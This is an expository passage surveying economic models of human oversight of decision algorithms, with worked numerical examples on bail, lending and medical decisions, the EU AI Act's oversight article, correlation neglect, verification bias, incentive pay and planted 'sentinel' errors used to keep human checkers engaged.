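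So Xu's reading overstates the law, though the economic argument may still apply in some cases. If an overseer examines every case and can override freely, he gets the action he prefers each time, just as if the designer had delegated the decision to him. The difference between oversight and delegation matters when he reviews only a sample or steps in only when something looks wrong. Article 14 leaves room for such arrangements because it requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. It also says that oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which may differ from minimizing the designer's loss.

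A designer can't avoid these duties by delegating every case. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates for the part of the Act that contains it:

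- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

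Whether human oversight will improve decisions is a separate question. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman abilities in overseers, who may end up simply approving what the system recommends. They also ask whether error rates are the right benchmark for human involvement. If its purpose is partly legitimacy, a calculation like Xu's measures only part of what the rule is meant to achieve.

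### Asking for a report instead

The designer could also keep the decision and ask the judge what he saw. In the example with a score of 50%, the first judge has no reason to lie, because he and the designer agree about what to do after either signal. Her loss is 0.10, as it was under delegation. The judge who releases only below 15% would always report a worrying signal. Knowing this, she would ignore him and release, losing 0.20 instead of the 0.30 she would lose by delegating. So if the judge answers honestly whenever he has no reason to lie, asking him is as good for her as the better of delegating and deciding without him. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows a related result, that asking an expert for a recommendation works as well as delegating to him when the principal can choose an expert with the prior beliefs she prefers.

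That condition about honesty is a weakness. If the designer expects an empty report, she ignores it, and the judge then has no reason to make it informative. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how much a principal can guarantee herself in the worst of several possible equilibria. The informed party in this model is more extreme than the judge because he wants the same thing whatever the truth is, like a loan applicant who always wants a larger loan. The principal also chooses a point on a scale, such as an amount of money, rather than one of two actions.

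In one of Iakovlev's examples, an audit company scores banks from 0 to 1. It wants to give high scores to banks with high standards and low scores to the rest. Each bank knows its own standards, wants a high score and dislikes risk (it values a score of $a$ at $\sqrt{a}$). Suppose 40% of banks have high standards. If the company asks the banks nothing, its best choice is to give them all zero, which gives it a payoff of 0.6.

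The company could instead commit to a rule. A bank that reports high standards gets a score of 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, while a bank that reports low standards gets 1/9 for certain. Both are worth 1/3 to the bank, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest. If banks answer honestly, the company's payoff rises to 0.667, but if they answer without regard to their standards, it is at most 0.578, which is worse than asking nothing. Iakovlev proves that, in general, a principal who commits fully to a rule can't guarantee herself more than she would get with no communication.

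The designer can remedy this by committing to a rule only part of the time. Suppose an algorithm scores half of the banks by a fixed rule, and a human auditor scores the other half after working out what each bank's answer implies. For simplicity, suppose also that the banks are indifferent to risk and that the auditor's score equals the probability that the bank has high standards. The algorithm gives 1 to banks that say their standards are high and 0 to banks that say they are not.

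Every bank wants a high score, so if some banks answer "yes" and others "no", both answers must lead to the same score. "Yes" earns one point more from the algorithm, so "no" must earn one point more from the auditor. The auditor must then give 1 after "no" and 0 after "yes", which requires the answers to show for certain which banks are good. So all the good banks must answer "no" and all the bad ones "yes", and the auditor learns which are which despite the reversed labels.

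The algorithm gets every one of its cases wrong in this example, which is a large loss to accept for honest information. The loss shrinks as automation increases. If the algorithm handles 99% of cases, its two average scores need to differ by only about 0.01 to offset the auditor's response. It can then use rules like the lottery above, which give the bank almost the same value after either answer but treat good and bad banks differently. Full automation would remove the incentive, so Iakovlev concludes that some chance of human review is essential. This doesn't contradict Xu, because Xu's human has different aims from the designer, while Iakovlev's reviewer shares the principal's aims and someone else holds the private information.

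A yes-or-no question can be the best one to ask even when the informed party knows much more than the answer can convey, because extra answers give him more ways to be vague. With three types of bank, for example, Iakovlev shows that any rule with an equilibrium in which all three report honestly also has one in which the top two types give the same answer and the lowest type sometimes gives it too. Under some technical assumptions, the principal can maximize her guaranteed payoff by allowing two answers and choosing the rule that makes the human reviewer's actions after each answer differ as much as possible.

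In Iakovlev's insurance example, with three levels of risk, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 with no question and 0.23 with a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant is the safest type. A question with three possible answers could raise the payoff to 0.27, but only if applicants answer as the insurer hopes. When there are only two types, and only one way of answering moves the reviewer's action as far as possible, the guaranteed payoff equals the best possible one.

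These guarantees do not cover equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer. Iakovlev cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid such behaviour, but none of the rules in the model can prevent it. The guarantees also require the informed party to respond to very small incentives. When the algorithm handles 99% of cases, a bank has to care about a difference of 0.01 in its average score and about a review that happens once in a hundred cases.

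## What theory predicts when the decision-maker misreads the signal or cannot learn from outcomes

Suppose again that the judge has the same costs as the designer and feels no penalty for overriding the algorithm. He can still use its information poorly if he misunderstands what it adds to his own, or if he never finds out how accurate it is. His decisions may then look like those of a judge who fears blame, but protecting him from blame would not improve them.

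### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of defendants are in the bad state. The court file shows a missed hearing for 60% of bad defendants and 30% of good ones. Before the judge reads the file, the odds that a defendant is bad are 1 to 9. A missed hearing is twice as common among bad defendants, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. A judge who detains only when the probability is above 25% would release this defendant.

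Suppose the court now installs an algorithm that recommends detention whenever the file contains a missed hearing. The recommendation adds nothing to what the judge has already read. But if he treats it as an independent opinion, he doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9 (31%), and detains. Of every 1,000 defendants, 330 have missed a hearing, and 270 of those are good. If the loss is 1 for detaining a good defendant and 3 for releasing a bad one, detaining all 330 raises the judge's total loss from 300 to 390.

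Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. It can be much larger when the bad state is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. If the AI always repeated the doctor's finding, the chance after two flags would still be 6.5%. If it repeated the finding for a random half of patients and judged the rest independently, the chance would be about 10.5%.

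The paper also works out when double-counting outweighs the value of the AI's new information. In its model, the human estimates a number instead of choosing between two actions, and the loss is the squared error. The *precision* of a signal is one divided by its variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of the prior, $\tau_H$ that of the human's signal and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's information that the human already has. A human who treats the two signals as independent has an expected loss of

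$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + 2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the sum of the three precisions. The loss would be $1/T$ if the signals really were independent, and the rest is the harm from overlap. The human alone would lose $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ and the AI alone $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$.

Comparing these losses gives the paper's four regimes. Besides complementarity, they are *augmentation*, where the AI improves the human's decisions, *impairment*, where it makes them worse, and *automation*, where the AI alone does best. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$.

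| Overlap $\lambda$ | The AI helps the human if $\tau_A$ is above | The AI alone is best if $\tau_A$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 85% | Never | 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$, so a court that starts with a weak algorithm and improves it may see decisions get worse before they get better. Complementarity becomes impossible when the overlap exceeds

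$$\bar\lambda = \frac12 + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)},$$

which is 75% in this example.

However, the loss formula implies that the AI can never raise the human's loss by more than an eighth compared with deciding unassisted. The judge with the court file did worse than that because his misreading moved 330 identical defendants across his threshold at once.

The paper concludes that automation eventually becomes unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way, but this depends on what information the AI can get. In the paper's set-up, an AI improves by drawing more facts from a fixed pool, and some of what the human knows lies outside that pool. If the pool contains as much information as the human has and the overlap is 25%, the AI's precision stops rising at 1, well short of 2.56, and the assisted human remains the best decision-maker. His loss is 0.389,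 compared with 0.5 for either party alone and 0.385 for a human who allows for the overlap correctly. A judge who learns a lot in the courtroom may be in this position.

The remedy the paper suggests is to train AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. An interface could also show which part of a prediction is new to the user. (Neglect is not the only way to misread a prediction, since people in some experiments give the AI too little weight.)

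Unlike a penalty, correlation neglect can cause bad overrides. Suppose one in three defendants is bad, so the odds are 1 to 2. A missed hearing doubles the odds, but other data, which only the algorithm has, divide them by four, giving a score of 20%. The judge should release at that score, but if he counts the missed hearing again, he gets 33% and detains the defendant against the algorithm's advice. A judge who feared blame for overrides would never make this mistake. The two explanations also make different predictions when the algorithm uses only information the judge lacks. In that case neglect does no harm, but a penalty would still distort his decisions.

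### When the decision-maker has little attention to spare

A person may understand an algorithm's output perfectly and still not have time to examine the rest of the case. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt study this using *rational inattention*, in which people choose how much to find out and the mental effort required is proportional to how much their uncertainty falls.

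Imagine a loan officer who gains 1 from each correct decision, whether he lends to a good applicant or refuses a bad one. Let $\mu$ be the share of good applicants, $\kappa$ the cost of a unit of information, and $K = e^{1/\kappa}$. He examines applications only if

$$\frac{1}{K+1} < \mu < \frac{K}{K+1},$$

and he then examines them just enough to be right with probability $K/(K+1)$. Outside this range, he refuses or accepts everyone without looking. If $K = 4$, for example, he examines applications when between 20% and 80% of applicants are good, and he is right about 80% of those he examines.

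The machine in the model perfectly checks one part of the application, such as whether the applicant's accounts are genuine, without using any of the officer's attention. Failing the check proves that an applicant is bad, but passing only makes him more likely to be good. The table shows new calculations from the paper's formulas, per 1,000 applicants. Effort is the average number of bits of information the officer gains by examining an application himself.

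| Good applicants, overall | Good applicants, among those who pass | Bad loans, without and with the machine | Good applicants refused, without and with | Effort, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 0, 30 | 150, 30 | 0, 0.08 |
| 30% | 60% | 33, 67 | 167, 33 | 0.16, 0.12 |
| 50% | 90% | 100, 56 | 100, 0 | 0.28, 0 |

The total number of mistakes falls in every row, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that it never rises. But in the middle row, bad loans double. The officer knows that 70% of applicants are bad, so without the machine he leans towards refusal, and most of his mistakes are good applicants he turned away. Among applicants who pass the machine's check, 60% are good, so he leans towards lending, and most of his mistakes are bad loans. The officer counts both errors equally, so he is better off, but a bank that regarded a bad loan as more than four times as harmful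 as a lost customer would be worse off.

The machine can increase or decrease the officer's mental effort. In the last row, he stops examining applications because a pass is convincing enough. In the first row, he refused everyone without reading their applications until the machine identified a group worth examining. *Human and Machine* finds that accurate input can increase effort even for someone who already examined cases, if he finds it hard enough to sustain attention. For example, if the officer in the middle row were busier and stopped at 75% accuracy, he would learn 0.070 bits per applicant without the machine and 0.080 with it.

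If bad loans doubled after a lender introduced an algorithm, the loan officer might have limited attention or be afraid to contradict the algorithm. An auditor could test this by giving him fewer applications. If limited attention were the cause, he would find it easier to examine each one carefully and would make fewer errors, while a promise not to blame him for overrides would have no effect. Limited attention of this kind could not explain a fall in overall accuracy after the algorithm was introduced.

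### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

If a person cannot read a whole file, an algorithm could choose what he reads, as in the model of Guo and Spiess. The algorithm has access to every feature of a case, $X$, uses a rule $\sigma$ to select a set $I$ of at most $k$ features, and reveals their values, $X_I$. A sophisticated reader considers why he is seeing these facts and uses the probabilities $P(X \mid X_I, \sigma(X)=I)$, while a naive reader uses $P(X \mid X_I)$.

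A new example shows why the best rule depends on the judge who reads the signal. Suppose a defendant can have two warning signs, a missed hearing and no fixed address. Each is present for half of defendants, independently of the other. A released defendant needs one check-in a week for each sign present. The judge orders a number of weekly check-ins, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the number needed. The algorithm may show the judge only one of the two facts.

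| Rule | Loss, naive judge | Loss, sophisticated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always show whether there was a missed hearing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show that fact if both signs are present or both absent, and otherwise show nothing | 0.125 | 0 |
| Show that fact if both signs are present or both absent, and otherwise show the address | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the last rule, a sophisticated judge who sees the address knows that exactly one sign is present, so he orders one check-in and is always right. The naive judge learns only about the address. If there is none, he orders 1.5 check-ins on average, because he thinks a missed hearing is as likely as not. He does better under the middle rule because his guess when he sees nothing, one check-in, happens to be correct. So showing fewer facts can improve a naive judge's decisions even when the algorithm could show more.

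In this example, the rule that is best for naive judges is also perfect for sophisticated ones, but that isn't true in general. Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for naive readers can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for sophisticated ones. Using a rule designed for sophisticated readers with naive ones can also be arbitrarily bad. They still favour designing for naive readers, partly because a sophisticated reader always does at least as well as a naive one under the same rule. Another reason is that finding the best rule for naive readers is tractable as long as $k$ is fixed, while finding it for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

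A simpler method, tested on survey data covering about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, selects facts for each home one at a time, according to how much each adds. With up to ten facts, it reduced the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. That last result may not carry over to bail, where the algorithm doesn't have the outcome. In the model, the algorithm has access to everything the right decision depends on, so it can leave out true facts that would mislead the reader about a particular case.

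The judge sees no recommendation to override, so a penalty for overrides shouldn't affect him unless he reads the selected facts as a hint. A court could test for naivety by explaining the selection rule. The explanation would change a naive judge's decisions if he understood it, but not those of a judge who feared blame for ignoring a hint, because that judge would already have understood the rule.

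A decision-maker can also give information the wrong weight. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm selects. In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her mean squared error is 0.14 if she sees no tests, 0.2525 if she sees all three, and 0.0925 if she sees only the last two. Leaving out the most informative test is therefore best for a single prediction.

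Withholding the misunderstood test may not be best if the doctor learns from using it. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests then gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for each later one, while showing only the last two gives 0.0925 for the first and 0.09 for each later one. Withholding the test is therefore better over two patients, but showing it is better over three or more. Noti and colleagues prove that a designer can always do as well as possible by showing the same set of features every time, and that this set becomes more informative as the designer gives more weight to the future. Their model assumes that the doctor always learns from the tests she uses, whereas a judge who detains a defendant does not see what the defendant would have done if released.

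### What detention hides

Bail data are selectively labelled. They record no outcome for defendants the judge detains, so nobody can show that detaining a particular defendant was a mistake. A judge can therefore be proved wrong after overriding a recommendation to detain, but not after overriding a recommendation to release.

Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 100 defendants. The judge releases 70, of whom seven have bad outcomes, and detains the other 30. Releasing everyone could have led to anywhere from seven to 37 bad outcomes. Applying the released defendants' rate to all 100 gives an estimate of ten, but this assumes that the judge's overrides contained no information about risk. The true number is higher if he saw real signs of risk in court, while ten may be about right if he was merely nervous. The records are consistent with both explanations, and researchers who study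 courts also lack the outcomes that detained defendants would have had if released.

In other settings, the safe action reveals the state. A biopsy shows whether the patient has cancer, so it can prove a cautious override wrong. A doctor who sends a patient home may not find out for years, if ever, whether the patient had cancer.

### Why the judge may never learn whether the algorithm is better

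Someone who works with an algorithm for years might seem bound to discover how good it is. A model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, shows how he can fail. The machine is either better or worse than the person who supervises it, and he doesn't know which. In terms of bail, each round works like this:

1. A defendant arrives. The judge's impression favours release or detention, and so does the machine's recommendation.
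2. The judge estimates the risk. He gives the machine's recommendation more weight the more strongly he believes that the machine is the better one.
3. If he releases, he sees the outcome and updates his belief about the machine.
4. If he detains, he leaves his belief unchanged.

De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last step *verification bias*. The numbers below are new calculations using their formulas for the usual bail case, in which 20% of defendants are bad and the threshold is 25%.

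| | Favours release for good defendants | Favours release for bad defendants | Loss per 1,000 defendants if it decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's impression | 75% | 25% | 350 |
| Better machine | 90% | 10% | 140 |
| Worse machine | 60% | 40% | 560 |

If the judge believes the probability that he has the better machine is above 67%, he always follows the machine. Below 31%, he always follows his own impression. Between 31% and 67%, he chooses release whenever the machine recommends it or his own impression points to it.

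Suppose the decision-maker has the worse machine but starts out 90% sure that it is the better one, so he follows it. The better machine recommends releasing a good defendant with probability 0.9, and the worse one does so with probability 0.6. Each time a released defendant turns out to be good, he therefore multiplies the odds that he has the better machine by 1.5. For a bad defendant, the probabilities of recommending release are 0.1 and 0.4, so he multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. With the worse machine, six out of seven released defendants are good. A typical run of seven releases thus multiplies the odds by $1.5^6 \times 0.25$, or about 2.8, and he grows more confident in the machine even though he would decide better without it.

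The decision-maker may be unlucky and see enough bad releases early to go back to relying on his own impression. He then sees what the machine recommended for the people he decided to release, and his belief tends to move towards the truth. But there is at least a 59% chance that he never loses enough confidence to stop following the machine. In that case he ends up certain that the machine is better, and his loss is 560 instead of the 350 he would have had without it. The extra harm is mostly needless detentions, which he can't see.

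Missing outcomes alone do not explain why the decision-maker mistakes the worse machine for the better one. The worse machine recommends detention for 44% of defendants and the better one would do so for 26%, so each recommendation to detain is evidence that he has the worse one. He ignores this evidence because he updates his beliefs only after releases. He could also have noticed that 14% of releases went wrong, when he should expect 3% with the better machine.

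In their online appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a person always learns the truth if he sees every outcome or also updates correctly on unverified cases. In the bail example, giving the unverified cases about 31% of their proper weight would be enough. A court might therefore solve the problem simply by telling judges how often the machine recommends each action. However, the model assumes that the judge knows the exact error rates of both possible machines. A real judge doesn't know these rates, and he may be unable to estimate how often a machine wrongly recommends detention because he can't see what detained defendants would have done.

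### Doubting a better machine forever

A biopsy example shows the opposite failure more clearly. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease and the doctor orders a biopsy when the risk is at least 20%. The accuracies are the same as in the bail example, with sick patients replacing good defendants, healthy patients replacing bad ones, and "favours biopsy" replacing "favours release". The doctor follows the machine when she thinks it is more likely than not to be the better judge, and otherwise follows her own judgement.

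This time she has the better machine. Out of 1,000 patients, it recommends biopsies for 260, of whom 180 are sick. It also correctly advises against testing 720 healthy patients, but she learns nothing from them because she doesn't test them. She does notice the 80 needless biopsies. A typical run of 13 biopsies includes nine sick patients and four healthy ones, which multiplies the odds that the machine is better by $1.5^9 \times 0.25^4$, or about 0.15. She loses confidence and returns to her own judgement. Now she tests patients the machine would have advised against testing, and many of them turn out to be healthy, so her confidence recovers and she starts to follow it again, and the cycle repeats forever.

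Which beliefs persist depends on how often the action that reveals the outcome is the right one. It is right for good defendants in the bail example, where the action is release, and for sick patients in the biopsy example, where it is the biopsy.

| Share of such cases | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28% | She wavers forever | She learns the truth |
| Between 28% and 70% | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
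| Above 70% | She learns the truth | She becomes certain, but possibly of the wrong answer |

The percentages come from the example's accuracies, but the pattern is general in the model.

Mistrust of machines changes these results, sometimes for the better. De Véricourt and Gurkan model it as extra weight on the machine's visible errors. In the bail example, a judge who gave each error between about 1.8 and 2.6 times its proper weight would learn the truth about either machine, because his mistrust would offset the evidence he ignores. With more mistrust, he might permanently reject the better machine.

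According to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, ESMT Berlin's summary of the research, a person who keeps overriding an algorithm is not necessarily averse to algorithms. The wavering doctor is neither averse to them nor avoiding blame. A penalty for overrides would make her follow the machine too often, at a rate that did not depend on recent results. In the learning model, she overrides more after a run of needless biopsies and less after she has gone back to her own judgement for a while. A hospital could distinguish between these two explanations by following up the patients she sends home and showing her the results, which would end the wavering but would not remove a penalty.

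The judge who always follows a machine less accurate than himself is harder to classify from his decisions, because a very large penalty would produce the same ones. But he would say the machine is more accurate than he is, whereas a judge who followed it only out of fear of the penalty could know it was worse.

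## What theory predicts about effort, pay and reputation

In most of the models so far, the decision-maker gets his private information without effort. In practice, a judge has to read the file, and a hiring manager has to call an applicant's former employers. An algorithm affects how much of this work seems worth doing. It also lets employers and colleagues compare the decision-maker's choices with its recommendations, so he may worry about what following it suggests about his ability.

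### Giving someone authority so that he investigates

Athey and colleagues adapt a model of authority that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997. In one of their examples, a firm and its hiring manager favour different applicants. Most applicants are unsuitable, so hiring one at random would be worse than leaving the post empty.

The firm gains $B$ from its own favourite applicant and $\alpha B$ from the manager's. The manager gains $b$ from his own favourite and $\beta b$ from the firm's. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning that the two sides agree more. With probability $E$, the algorithm learns what every applicant is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The manager learns this with probability $e$, which he can raise by working harder. The side with authority picks its favourite if it has found one, and otherwise takes the other side's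 suggestion.

If the manager has authority, finding his favourite gets him $b$ instead of the $\beta b$ he would get from the algorithm's suggestion, if it makes one. An extra unit of $e$ is therefore worth $(1-\beta E)b$ to him. If the algorithm has authority, his research matters only when the algorithm has found nothing, so the extra unit is worth $(1-E)b$, which is less unless he likes the firm's favourite as much as his own. Athey and colleagues say a person in this position is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

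The table shows new calculations from these payoffs. The firm gains 1 from its favourite option and 0.9 from the manager's. The manager gains 0.8 from his favourite option and 0.4 from the firm's, and effort $e$ reduces his payoff by $e^2/2$.

| Algorithm's reliability, $E$ | Effort if the manager decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if the algorithm decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.80 | 0.720 | – | – |
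| 20% | 0.72 | 0.704 | 0.64 | 0.661 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.680 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.848 | 0.16 | 0.829 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 0.929 | 0.04 | 0.952 |

The firm should let the manager decide unless the algorithm's reliability is above 87.5%. He will choose his own favourite when he finds one, but the firm loses little from that and gains from his extra work. Xu's designer had no such reason to delegate, because the judge in that model got his signal without effort. (Athey and colleagues also give a simplified condition for when the algorithm should decide, but it has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down. It implies that authority should go to people whose effort hardly responds to it, when the payoffs imply the opposite.)

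The table also shows why a firm might limit an algorithm's reliability. With the manager in charge, an algorithm that is 20% reliable leaves the firm worse off than having none, because he works less and the algorithm seldom makes up for it. The algorithm helps only when its reliability is above 40%. With these effort costs, the firm does best with either the most reliable algorithm available or none. Athey and colleagues prove that the firm always prefers a more reliable algorithm if the manager's interests are far enough from its own, or if his effort responds little enough to the algorithm. Otherwise, it may prefer a less reliable one, even if the firm and the manager agree completely about whom to hire.

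The firm can also make the algorithm biased. Suppose it is 50% reliable but suggests someone worth 0.9 to the firm and only 0.08 to the manager. He now has more to lose from relying on it, so his effort rises from 0.60 to 0.76, and the firm's payoff rises from 0.74 to 0.79. Athey and colleagues call this an *antagonistic AI*. It works only if the manager has authority, because the bias doesn't change his effort when the algorithm has it. He must also prefer the suggested applicant to an empty post, or he will ignore the suggestion.

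*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) likewise finds that the loss of effort can outweigh what an unreliable AI contributes. In one version of the model, effort changes abruptly, rather than falling smoothly, at the reliability level where the person's trust in the AI flips.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Athey and colleagues leave pay out of their model, and an obvious alternative to authority is to pay people for getting cases right. Suppose an algorithm errs in a share $p$ of cases. A worker can accept its output unread, or he can check it at a cost of 1 and catch 90% of its errors. If he earns a bonus $R$ for each correct result, checking raises his chance of earning it from $1-p$ to $1-0.1p$. He therefore checks only if

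$$0.9\,p\,R \ge 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R \ge \frac{1}{0.9\,p}.$$

The bonus has to be about 11 if the algorithm errs in 10% of cases and about 111 if it errs in 1%. Nearly all of this money is paid for cases the algorithm got right, where the worker would have earned the bonus without looking.

Suppose also that each error left in the final result costs the firm 200.

| Algorithm's error rate | Bonus needed | Firm's cost per case with checking | Firm's cost per case without checking |
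|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 4.6 | 9.3 | 48 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 5% | 22.2 | 23.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 111.1 | 111.2 | 2 |

The firm prefers the algorithm that errs in 24% of cases to one that errs in 10% or 5%. With the algorithm that errs in 1% of cases, the firm stops paying for checks and accepts the errors. A check would still be worthwhile, because it would save the firm 1.8 on average and cost the worker only 1.

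Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the *human–AI contracting paradox*. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may rationally limit its use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They also find that oversight is cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. For example, suppose all the errors of the 1% algorithm fall in a recognisable 5% of cases, where it is wrong one time in five. The firm can then offer a bonus of 5.6 on those cases only, at an average cost of less than 0.3 across all cases.

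Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result for any payment rule that depends only on which of a worker's results are correct. Such rules include random spot checks, comparisons with other workers and bonuses for high overall accuracy. If pay is linear in the number of correct results, as in the table, it must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$ to sustain a given level of effort. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the paper shows that pay must grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/p)$ under any of these rules, which is slower but still without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

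Judging the worker on long runs of cases can postpone the collapse. With a 1% error rate, a prize of 186 for 100 correct results in a row is enough to make the worker check every case. This costs the firm about 1.7 per case instead of 111, although someone has to verify all 100 results. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, runs of 100 would cost about 112 per case, and the firm would need runs of 10,000 to bring the cost back to 1.7. The impossibility result therefore seems to require that the number of cases stays fixed as the algorithm improves.

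The collapse also depends on the rule that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine the worker 110 for each error, it could pay him just 1.11 for each correct result and he would still check. Few employees could pay such a fine or would accept the risk of one.

A related problem arises when AI makes mediocre work easier. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker whose high effort always succeeds and whose low effort succeeds with probability $q$. The firm sees only whether the work succeeded. If high effort costs the worker $c_H$ and low effort costs him $c_L$, he will choose high effort only if he earns at least $(c_H - c_L)/(1-q)$ for a success.

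Suppose a success is worth 8 to the firm, $q$ is one half, and the worker has no better offer elsewhere. Without AI, high effort costs the worker 3 and low effort costs him 1. The firm pays 4 for a success and keeps 4, and the worker is left with 1 after his effort. AI then reduces the costs to 2.75 and 0.25. High effort is easier than before, but inducing it now takes a wage of 5, which would leave the firm 3. The firm does better with low effort, which needs an average wage of only 0.25 and leaves the firm 3.75 and the worker nothing after his effort. Both are worse off than without AI. Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can adopt AI on their own may do so even when this is the result. Colliard and Zhao describe a similar mechanism, in which better AI makes a worker who shirks more likely to succeed and so raises the pay needed to motivate him.

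### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to make the algorithm wrong on purpose in a known share $\rho$ of cases and pay a bonus $b$ for each of these errors that the worker corrects. They call these cases *sentinels*. Let $q(e)$ now be the chance that effort $e$ catches an error and $c(e)$ the cost of that effort. A worker who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which

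$$\rho\,b\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

This condition doesn't depend on the algorithm's own error rate. In the example with 90% detection, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying 22.2 for each one caught is enough to make the worker check everything. The average payment is 1 per case, however good the algorithm is. A worker who never checked would earn nothing under this scheme, but he would still have earned the accuracy bonus 99% of the time, which is why accuracy pay cost 111.

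With only two possible actions, though, a worker could collect the bonus by overriding every recommendation without reading it. This would correct all the planted errors but make nearly all the other results wrong. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a worker who finds no error accepts the algorithm's output. In practice, the firm could also pay about 1.2 for each correct result on an ordinary case. Checking would then be the worker's best choice again, and his total pay would be about 2.1 per case.

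Workers must also be unable to recognise a sentinel without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the algorithm's output or reusing real mistakes that someone has already corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as sentinels, but the firm needs a stock of them. A court could hardly give a judge a false recommendation about a real defendant, so it would have to use practice cases. Even then, it would know the right answer only for past defendants whom judges had released.

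Yin and colleagues tested a method that combines sentinels with a rule for choosing which data people should label. Reaching a given precision cost about 80% less on a survey about the 2020 US election and about 70% less on a set of protein data. But the workers were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show whether real people would respond the same way.

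### Overriding to look skilled

A person who wants to save effort follows the algorithm too often. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, explains why someone might follow it too rarely even if he understands it perfectly and checking it takes no effort.

In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. He is either skilled or unskilled, with equal probability, and only he knows which. An algorithm also makes a prediction, and it is more accurate than an unskilled worker but less accurate than a skilled one. The worker and his manager both see the algorithm's prediction, but only the worker sees his signal. After he makes his forecast and the outcome occurs, the manager revises her belief about his skill. The worker cares only about that belief, perhaps because his next wage depends on it.

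Suppose half the workers are skilled, and that a skilled worker's signal is right 90% of the time, an unskilled worker's 60% and the algorithm 70%. It would be efficient for skilled workers to use their own signals and for unskilled workers to follow the algorithm. Forecasts would then be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% if all workers used their own signals.

Efficient use of the algorithm can't last, however. If only skilled workers ever overrode it, an override would prove that a worker was skilled even if his forecast was wrong, so every unskilled worker would want to override it too. But if all of them did so whenever their signals disagreed with the algorithm, an override would prove nothing about skill, and they would do better to follow the algorithm's more accurate prediction.

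Weitzner shows that there is exactly one equilibrium in which forecasts tell the manager something about skill. Skilled workers always report their own signals. Unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it with probability $\gamma$ and override it otherwise, and $\gamma$ has to make the two choices equally good for their reputations. Solving Weitzner's equation for these accuracies gives $\gamma \approx 0.22$, so they override in 78% of conflicts. The manager's belief that the worker is skilled then depends on what she sees:

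| | Algorithm was right | Algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker followed it | 57% | 16% |
| Worker overrode it | 24% | 66% |

When an unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm is right 61% of the time. Following it gives him an expected reputation of $0.61 \times 57\% + 0.39 \times 16\%$, or about 41%. Overriding it gives $0.61 \times 24\% + 0.39 \times 66\%$, which is also about 41%.

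The share of correct forecasts is

$$\tfrac12\big(v_H + \gamma\,v_A + (1-\gamma)\,v_L\big) \approx 76.1\%,$$

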